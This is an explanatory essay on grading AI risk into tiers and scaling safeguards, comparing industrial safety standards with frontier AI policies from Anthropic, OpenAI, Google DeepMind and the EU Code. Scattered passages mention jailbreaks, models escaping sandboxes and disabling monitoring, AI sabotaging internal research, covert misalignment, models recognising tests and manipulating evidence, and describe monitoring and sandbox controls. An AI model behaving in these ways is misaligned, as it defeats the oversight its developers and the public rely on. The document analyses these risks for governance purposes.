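A team that grades risks one at a time can approve every one of them and still end up with a dangerous project. If n independent risks each have probability p, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For ten independent risks of 1% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. For a hundred such risks it is about 63%, yet a rule that accepts any risk below 2% would accept all of them.

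The formula assumes the harms are independent, which is often a poor assumption for AI. The ten harms might all depend on one trick for getting past the model's safeguards. In that case the chance of at least one harm is only 1%, but if one happens, all ten do. The expected number of harms is 0.1 in both cases. The correlated case is worse if ten harms at once do more damage than ten spread over many years. That is probably true for something like attacks on hospitals, because hospitals attacked at the same time can't send patients to each other.

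Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a developer to judge the overall systemic risk of a model as well as each risk separately. The Code leaves the method to the developer, who has to describe and justify it. Grades such as "moderate" and "high" are little help in judging overall risk, since nobody knows how to combine three "moderate" risks and one "high" risk into a single level.

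Risks also accumulate across companies. If ten developers each release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the public faces a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe, although each developer can correctly report 1%. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of risk management mostly concern individual companies, while society bears their combined risk. They want more standardised tiers partly so that governments can see the total risk and work out which systems contribute to it. They also worry that different systems could interact to cause harms that no developer could find by testing only its own model.

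### Grading by capability

Developers of frontier models mostly grade risk by capability, meaning what the model can do in tests. Measure 4.1 of the Code makes this the standard method. For each systemic risk, the developer defines tiers in terms of capabilities. It may also use other metrics, such as the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A developer may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

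The scale must include a tier that the developer's models have not reached. Otherwise, the successor to a model that had already passed the top tier could be ten times as capable and still get the same grade, and nothing in the developer's protocol would call for stronger safeguards. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions. A company that expects to reach a tier in six months then knows how long it has to prepare the safeguards.

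Capability tests are popular because they are fairly simple. A team can give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count the successes without knowing how many criminals want to carry out such attacks or what they would target. But this also means the tests measure only part of the risk. Before any harm occurs, someone has to want to cause it, get access to the model, get past its safeguards, and carry out whatever steps the model can't do.

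Some invented numbers show how much these steps matter. Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year try to use a model for attacks, that 5% of them get past the vetting and the filters, that 10% of those succeed, and that a successful attack does €50 million of damage. The expected damage is

20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × €50 million = €5 million a year

Now suppose the developer publishes the model's parameters, so that anyone can run it without filters. All 20 groups get access, and the expected damage rises to €100 million. The model's score on every capability test, and so its tier, would stay the same even though the risk is twenty times as high.

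The estimate should also leave out what the groups would achieve without the model. If 4% of them would succeed anyway, the model adds only 6 percentage points to their chances, and the estimate falls from €100 million to €60 million. Caputo and colleagues mention biology evaluations that account for this by measuring how much a model helps people compared with a simple internet search.

Risk can also rise while the model stays the same. A skilled criminal group may form, or somebody may discover a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) and post it online. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to grade released models again when the threats change. They doubt that companies can do all of this alone, because governments are better placed to find out what malicious groups can do.

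Even as a measure of capability, a test gives only a lower bound, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different instructions, better tools or more time. Failing to draw out everything a model can do is called under-elicitation.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each independent try. Testers who run the task once have a 90% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who can run it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. More testing narrows this gap slowly. If the model fails all 30 of the testers' tries, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time.

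Testers can also underestimate a model's risk if they test a version that has learned to refuse. A refusal counts as a failure at the task, but someone who steals the model may be able to remove this training. The Code therefore requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". They must also give outside evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

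Some of the gap can't be closed before release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. They build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and plan over many steps, or they let the model reason for longer before it answers. A model that was below a threshold on release day may be above it a year later with the same parameters. Developers allow for this with a safety margin, applying the stronger safeguards somewhat before a model's test scores reach the threshold.

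Although weak testing understates a model's capability, a high capability score can still overstate the risk. A model that does well in a tidy test environment may be much less useful to a real criminal, who has to deal with live defences and can't try again after setting off an alarm.

### Grading by training compute

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Before training, a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and the usual starting point is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training will take. For most large language models a common rule of thumb is

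operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers the model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The example is above that threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, so European law would treat it as one of the most capable models, while SB 53 would not cover it. A provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than the operation count suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the European threshold as posing systemic risk.

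Compute is useful because it roughly predicts capability. According to Caputo and colleagues, most high-risk models follow scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation, data and design that went into it. A developer can use these laws to assign a planned model to a preliminary tier. This early assignment matters for protections that must be ready when training starts, especially protection against theft, since a half-trained model is already worth stealing.

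Training compute fails as a proxy for risk in some predictable ways. A model that specialises in biology can be dangerous in that field with far less training compute than a general model needs. The measure also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, so two models trained with the same compute count the same even if one reasons for an hour and the other answers at once. As developers find more efficient training methods, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. A threshold that covered only the leading models when lawmakers wrote it could cover many ordinary ones a few years later and still miss a dangerous specialised model.

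An outside regulator also has to take the figure largely on trust. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results independently.

For these reasons, compute is best used as a first filter for deciding who has to look more closely. Caputo and colleagues describe a sequence of this kind, in which the developer forecasts a tier before training, tests the model at checkpoints to see whether the forecast was right, and tests it again when training ends and after the later adjustments that add refusals and new skills. If a checkpoint shows more capability than expected, the developer adds precautions without waiting for training to end. The developer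 can therefore correct a mistake in the first forecast as the evidence improves.

### The dispute over numbers

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether developers should go beyond capability tiers and put figures on the harm itself. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo and colleagues favour doing so where possible, with tiers of the form "X% chance of Y harm", as in the nuclear industry and aviation. The paper came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

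Proponents of numerical risk estimates argue that an estimate shows people what a system might do to them, while a capability score shows only that a dangerous ability exists. An estimate also shows what a safeguard achieves. Vetting customers makes an attack less likely and keeping backups makes it less damaging, but neither changes the system's capability tier. With estimates for each safeguard, a developer could choose the cheapest combination that reduces the risk enough.

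Their best case is cybersecurity, where companies and governments have a baseline from long experience of estimating risk, and existing reporting systems record many attacks. Minor harms should also appear before major ones, because attackers will use AI against weak systems before they succeed against well-defended ones. Analysts can then correct their estimates after each small incident. The method seems right, but this early warning depends on AI capabilities growing gradually. With Claude Mythos Preview, even the defenders of major operating systems had only the head start that Anthropic chose to give them.

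Other risks are much harder to quantify, and Caputo and colleagues accept that the error bars for some would be unacceptably large. If an AI system escaped human control, the outcome could be anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe, so any single figure for severity would be close to a guess. They think damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment may be inherently qualitative. For such risks, they suggest that a team write scenarios in advance, with the full harm as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower tiers. They would fall back on capability tiers only if scenarios don't work either. Their order of preference is nearly the reverse of current practice, in which capability comes first.

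Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are more cautious. They list the severity and likelihood of harm among the areas with unresolved problems, and deliberately propose no solutions. They find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly, and that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it. Seven people worked on both papers, and the two positions are compatible, since someone can think that figures are the right goal and also that nobody yet knows how to produce good ones.

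Ziosi and colleagues also sort open problems into three types. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because AI practice conflicts with established frameworks, and some because companies don't do what everyone agrees they should. A company that could estimate its cyber risk but doesn't has a problem of the last type, which a regulator can fix by requiring an estimate. Requiring an estimate for loss of control would produce a figure but no new knowledge.

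An estimate that multiplies several uncertain quantities can have a large error. Suppose it multiplies five, such as the number of attackers, their chance of getting access, their chance of success, the number of victims and the damage to each. If each quantity is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, some of the errors cancel out. The typical error in the result is then 3^√5, or a factor of about 12 in either direction. The range from low to high is about 140-fold, wider than the hundredfold range inside the matrix cell.

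Besides ranking risks approximately, a figure this rough shows which of the five quantities is worth investigating, which a matrix cell does not, and gives critics a specific assumption to challenge. But it can't show that a risk lies just below an acceptable limit. If a developer estimates a 0.8% chance of disaster and the limit is 1%, an error of this size could put the true chance near 10%.

Readers may remember the estimate without its range. A company with a product to launch also has some freedom in choosing each of the five quantities. If it shifts each one by a factor of two in its own favour, the estimate falls 32-fold without any single assumption looking unreasonable. Capability tiers are harder to manipulate in this way because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. That is a good reason to keep them even where a developer can estimate the harm, and to ask for an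 estimate's assumptions as well as its result.

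## How required safeguards rise with the level

A risk level takes effect only when someone attaches duties to it. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants turn the level into a failure rate that the system must stay below. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow a fixed list of measures for each level, and so do Canadian government departments that automate decisions. Developers of frontier models also began with lists, but the largest now increasingly choose their own safeguards and have to make a convincing case that they are enough.

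### A target failure rate

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too far. An engineer who applies it starts from two frequencies: how often the harm would occur without the safety system, and how often people can tolerate it. The required risk reduction is the first divided by the second:

required risk reduction = unmitigated frequency ÷ tolerable frequency

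Suppose the pressure in a reactor gets out of control once every ten years, and without protection the reactor would then explode and kill a worker. Suppose also that such an explosion is tolerable at most once every 5,000 years. The unmitigated frequency is 0.1 a year and the tolerable one is 0.0002, so the shutdown system has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which means it may fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it.

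The standard groups these factors into four safety integrity levels. For a system that the plant needs no more than about once a year, they are:

| Safety integrity level | Risk reduction | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A factor of 500 falls in level 2. If the reactor also has a relief valve that opens nine times out of ten, the valve reduces the risk by a factor of ten. As long as the valve and the shutdown system fail independently, the shutdown system only has to reduce the risk by a further factor of 50, which is level 1.

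Engineers can check whether a system meets its target because they know roughly how often its parts break. Suppose a part fails unnoticed at a rate of λ per year and technicians test it every T years. A failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average the part stays broken for half the interval. The chance that it is broken when the plant needs it is therefore about

λ × T ÷ 2

If λ is 0.004 (one failure in 250 years of operation) and technicians test the part every year, the result is 0.002, or exactly 1 in 500. If they test it every two years, the chance doubles to 1 in 250. That is still within level 2 but misses the target, so anyone who checked only the level would overlook the problem.

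In this design, each tenfold increase in risk calls for one more integrity level. This closely resembles the formula for the best level of effort, in which each tenfold increase in risk called for the same amount of additional effort.

AI developers sometimes publish percentages that look like failure rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's refusals fail 8.5% of the time, they reduce the risk by a factor of about 12, which would be enough for integrity level 1.

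That conclusion would be wrong, though, because the 8.5% applies to the attacks OpenAI selected. Criminals, unlike the pressure in a reactor, search for weaknesses by trying one wording after another. Once somebody finds a wording that works, it will probably work most of the time for everyone who copies it, at least until the developer blocks it.

The combined effect of several safeguards is also hard to calculate. Suppose a filter behind the model misses 5% of harmful answers. If the refusals and the filter fail independently, both fail about 0.4% of the time, which reduces risk by a factor of more than 200. But if every request that gets past the filter also gets past the refusals, both fail 5% of the time, and the factor is only 20. Nobody has measured, either, how often a catastrophe that has never happened would occur without safeguards.

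IEC 61508, the best-known numerical standard, has a similar problem with ordinary software. Software faults are present from the start, rather than developing through wear as they can in a valve, and they cause a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. The standard therefore lists recommended development techniques for each integrity level instead of assigning software a random failure rate. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above.

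Numerical targets can still work for AI when errors don't come from attackers. For example, a clinic can set a limit on how many genuine patient messages its filter marks as spam, and check every month whether the filter stays below it.

### A fixed list for each level

American laboratories have used biosafety levels since the 1980s, and the federal guidance describes four. At level 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, staff can work on an open bench. Level 2, for microbes such as salmonella, adds restricted access and enclosed cabinets for work that could send droplets into the air. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as tuberculosis bacteria. This level adds two sets of self-closing doors and ventilation that draws air into the laboratory. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits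 with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into a sealed cabinet.

The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A hospital can test blood for HIV at level 2, but a laboratory that produces the virus in large, concentrated amounts needs level 3.

An inspector can check many of the items on such a list by walking through the building. The lists also stay useful for a long time, because tuberculosis changes little from year to year and laboratories have decades of experience with how staff get infected.

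Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies the same idea to software. It took effect in 2019, and the government has revised it several times since. It covers federal departments that use automated systems to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and later publishes the results. The risk questions include whom the decision affects, how easily the department can reverse it, and what data the system uses.

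The answers produce a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the highest possible score. A score of up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and above 75% is level IV. Level I decisions tend to have small, brief effects that are easy to reverse, while the effects of level IV decisions are very large and permanent.

A second set of questions covers mitigation, including consultation, data quality and privacy. The department can deduct 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. A system with a raw score of 55% would be at level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 47%, which puts it at level II. A system with a raw score of 70% falls to about 60% and stays at level III.

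The level then determines the duties, including these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one source of expertise | At least one source | At least two sources |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff complete them |
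| Special approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The deduction moves the system with a raw score of 55% from level III, where a human must make the final decision, to level II, where the software can make it. That is reasonable if the mitigations make wrong decisions much rarer or easier to correct. But the questionnaire also awards points for measures like keeping an audit trail, which helps people investigate a wrong decision but doesn't prevent it. A department with 79% of the mitigation points gets no deduction, so it has a strong reason to look for one more point and to choose whichever is easiest to earn.

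The scheme nevertheless has a big advantage for a government with many departments. An official who knows little about machine learning can fill in the form, see which duties apply and tell whether the department has fulfilled them.

### How Anthropic moved from lists to arguments

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on biosafety levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the mitigations they would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level.

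In a February post about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it was too hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). The latest evaluations missed a three-month deadline by three days. Some evaluations didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

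According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the evaluation interval to six months in October 2024 and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how much further development would improve a model. For ASL-3, it swapped specific technical measures for overall standards that the safeguards had to meet. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a threshold.

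Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic now thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for ASL-3, so reaching that threshold would only prompt further tests and faster preparation of safeguards.

Anthropic did publish a long list of planned ASL-3 controls at the same time, but called the descriptions non-binding. The controls included fake model files to lure thieves, sweeps of offices for listening devices, and approval by other employees before anyone could access a model's parameters. In March 2025 the company also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It had found that dangerous capabilities don't naturally arrive in groups that match a single level.

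Version 3, from February 2026, completed the change. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards, but for future models it considers lists of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

For each capability threshold, the policy's main table lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The first threshold covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

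For its own models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it introduced, access-controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. The company expects to continuously meet its recommendation for the industry, but doesn't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting.

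The recommendation is that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this will probably require restrictions on the model or fast detection of misuse, together with a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get around them. It will probably also require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the software that employees install.

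In the other rows, the required argument rises with the threshold mainly because it has to cover more dangerous adversaries:

| What the model can do | Whom the argument must cover |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams |
| Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons | Well-funded and well-staffed groups |
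| Sabotage important work in a place that relies on it heavily | The AI system itself |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Groups backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI system itself |

For the last row, Anthropic wants controls that restrain even the developer's chief executive. It also thinks a developer would probably need security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A developer should also be suspicious of evidence at this level, because AI systems might have produced much of it and could have manipulated it.

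Anthropic's unconditional promises for itself rise less steadily than its recommendations, and fall furthest short of them where the model could do the most harm. For the last row, it plans to fund unconventional security research, keep central records of its AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, and publish reports for outside experts to review. But it says it can't "unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI, partly because the overall risk also depends on what competitors do. Feasibility is another reason, since RAND considers its fifth level currently impossible and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

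Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates what a required argument looks like in practice. Its section on sabotage by misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four further claims, two of which conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance because models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A critic can challenge any of these steps, but only with a lot of expertise and access to the evidence.

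### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

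In biology, for example, a model is rated High if it helps someone with basic training produce a known threat. It is rated Critical if it helps an expert create a dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the entire engineering process through laboratory equipment without a human.

The duties at High depend on the area:

| Area | During development | Before wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse before external release |
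| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse before external release, and against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | No further safeguards specific to this level |

The additional duty applies to cybersecurity because a model that can break into other people's systems might also be able to escape OpenAI's and disable the monitoring OpenAI needs to track every other risk. A model that is only a good research assistant poses less danger of this kind, and the main concern at High is to prepare for what comes next.

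For security, OpenAI has a list of required practices, which include multi-factor authentication, access only to what each job needs, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call day and night, and independent audits. For misuse, its method is closer to an argument. Staff identify each plausible way a user could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against it, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and how effective it has to be.

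The argument can rest on any of three claims: that users can't get the model to help, that monitoring will stop them before the harm becomes too large, or that OpenAI gives access only to people who won't misuse the model. A team that relies on monitoring might test what share of attacks the monitors detect and how long staff take to respond. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

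This restores some of the rigor of IEC 61508, because each safeguard has a measurable target. But the framework sets no general figures, so one team could require monitors to catch 90% of attacks and another 99%, and both would be following the procedure.

At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 framework doesn't specify these safeguards, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has defined safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were still missing. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) didn't report plans for a rewrite until August 2026,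 two weeks before the company designated Astra as Critical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the interim controls that the company introduced for Astra's development. Code that Astra writes has to run in a stronger sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI arranged its networks so that a break-in at one point shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Whenever Astra uses tools, monitoring programs examine its internal activity, reasoning and actions.

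OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. This gives some idea of the extra computing power a higher level requires, in addition to the engineering work and delays.

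Before release, OpenAI wanted protection against both malicious users and the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably, set stricter limits on accounts that seemed risky, and extended the monitoring for unauthorised actions to customers' use of the model. It accepted that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of security experts who defend systems.

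OpenAI has since moved further towards structured safety arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim because each new generation of models brings abilities that are hard to predict. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release.

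### Google DeepMind and the European Code

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from dangerous capabilities. The company identifies the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without additional mitigations, and calls them Critical Capability Levels. In its announcement of the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity" and reserves its most rigorous measures for these levels. It applies some mitigations before a model reaches them.

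The current version, 3.1, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and a stricter security standard called Security Level 2+. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both additions but finds the new governance section thin, with little outside accountability. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. Google DeepMind therefore also combines levels with a safety case, which it judges internally.

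*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including these three. It identifies capability thresholds that require new mitigations as a common element.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the same approach into commitments that a regulator can follow up on. Commitment 5 requires developers that sign to use safety mitigations that are appropriate to the systemic risk and withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The suitable measures depend partly on how the developer releases the model, since filters don't protect a model that anyone can download. The Code gives examples, such as removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse, and giving access in stages, but leaves the choice to the developer.

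Under Commitment 6, which covers security, the developer first sets a Security Goal that states whom it must protect against. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also reflect the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. A developer whose next model could help design biological weapons should therefore plan for more capable thieves before that model exists.

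The developer then needs security measures that meet the goal, and the Code does list some in an appendix. A signatory can use alternatives if they achieve the same objectives. For example, a company whose data centres don't allow one method of protecting a model's parameters can use another and explain why it is equally good. This flexibility keeps the list from becoming obsolete too quickly, but somebody has to judge whether the alternative is as good.

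### Which design works better?

A precise list makes missed requirements easy to spot, but following it strictly may lead to worse tests. In 2024, anybody with the dates could see that Anthropic had missed its evaluation deadline by three days, but the delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. Anthropic also found that the three-month interval made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

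A required argument avoids that problem, but two experts can read the same case and disagree about whether it is "strong", with no simple fact, such as a date or a missing lock, to settle the matter. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties, probably under national regulation, decide which developers must make arguments for safety and whether those arguments are adequate. Until then, the company that wants to release a model usually decides whether its own argument is good enough.

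Requiring developers to argue that a model is safe works better when the risk level itself is uncertain. Anthropic's recent models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. This uncertainty can delay stronger safeguards indefinitely if they apply only after somebody proves that a model has crossed a threshold. When the developer must instead show that the model is still safe without them, uncertainty is a reason to add them, as Anthropic did.

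Lists work best for measures that stay useful for years and for systems that exist in large numbers. Multi-factor authentication and approval by a second person will probably still make sense when the next model arrives. Employers may use thousands of different tools to sort job applicants, and no regulator has enough experts to read a long argument about each one. Frontier models have few developers, the attacks change quickly, and the potential harm justifies the cost of expert review. A sensible protocol for them would set a minimum list of measures and require an argument that these, plus any others the developer adds, are enough. OpenAI's framework and the Code come fairly close to this.

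### Scaling down: Anthropic and insider theft

Proportionality can also justify weaker safeguards. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

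The company reasoned that protection against these people would do little about the risks that had led it to create the standard. For chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model. For automated AI research, it was mostly worried that the AI would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

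This is a proper argument from proportionality, because it ties a safeguard to a specific path to harm. Whether it is right depends on how likely insider theft is and what the thief does afterwards. In the earlier invented example of 20 criminal groups, expected damage was €5 million a year with the developer's safeguards and €100 million if anyone could run the model without them. If an insider has a 1% chance each year of stealing the model and publishing it, that risk adds about €1 million a year in expected damage. This is much less than the €5 million expected even without theft, so Anthropic's priorities would be reasonable.

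But a developer can fix a jailbreak, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the published model stayed useful to criminals for five years, one theft would cause €475 million more damage. A 1% chance of that is €4.75 million in expected damage, almost as much as the damage from everything else. Anthropic's changelog contains no such estimate, so readers can follow the reasoning but can't tell how close the decision was.

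Anthropic's current policy covers insider threats again at higher levels. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that even employees with the greatest possible access be unable to gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The Code also requires the Security Goal to cover insider threats, but leaves room for judgement about how sophisticated those insiders might be. Removing a safeguard at one level is easier to defend when the protocol specifies the level at which it must be restored.

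## When the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains in a project even with good safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Regulators and companies use four main rules to decide. The first is a fixed limit, which forbids any risk above a set number. The second is the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which requires more safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The third comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risk as far as technically feasible and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The fourth allows a project to go ahead if its benefits outweigh its risks.

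The rules conflict when a useful system's last known flaw is expensive to fix. Suppose a company has built software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Hospitals would use it for 500,000 patients a year, and it would save 40 lives a year by spotting heart attacks and strokes sooner. But it tends to miss a rare kind of internal bleeding, so one patient a year would die who would otherwise have lived. The company could remove the flaw for £18 million by collecting scans from hospitals around the world and retraining the software. It expects to replace the software after five years.

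### A fixed limit

Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The flaw in the hospital software gives each patient a 1 in 500,000 risk. If the company set its limit at 1 in 10,000, it could release the software unrepaired, even if the repair cost only £100. If it set the limit at 1 in a million, it would have to hold the software back, even though each year of delay would cause 40 deaths and prevent one.

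A fixed limit on risk is easy to understand, and a company can't argue it away once it has a product to sell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the maximum risk they will accept, partly so that outsiders can examine it. Most developers of frontier models use capability thresholds instead, according to Ziosi and colleagues. These thresholds trigger stronger safeguards but don't limit how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place.

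Limits on the risk to each person also work badly for catastrophes. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000, which the nuclear limit would just allow, but the expected death toll would be 800,000 a year. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 50 people. A limit for accidents that could kill billions would have to be far lower.

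### As low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP rule goes back to a British court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when an unsupported part of an underground road collapsed, and the Board argued that propping up all its roads would cost too much. The Court of Appeal found against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and can leave out a safeguard only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two.

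The Health and Safety Executive later divided risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is intolerable except in unusual circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. If the same bands applied to patients, the hospital software would fall near the bottom of the middle band.

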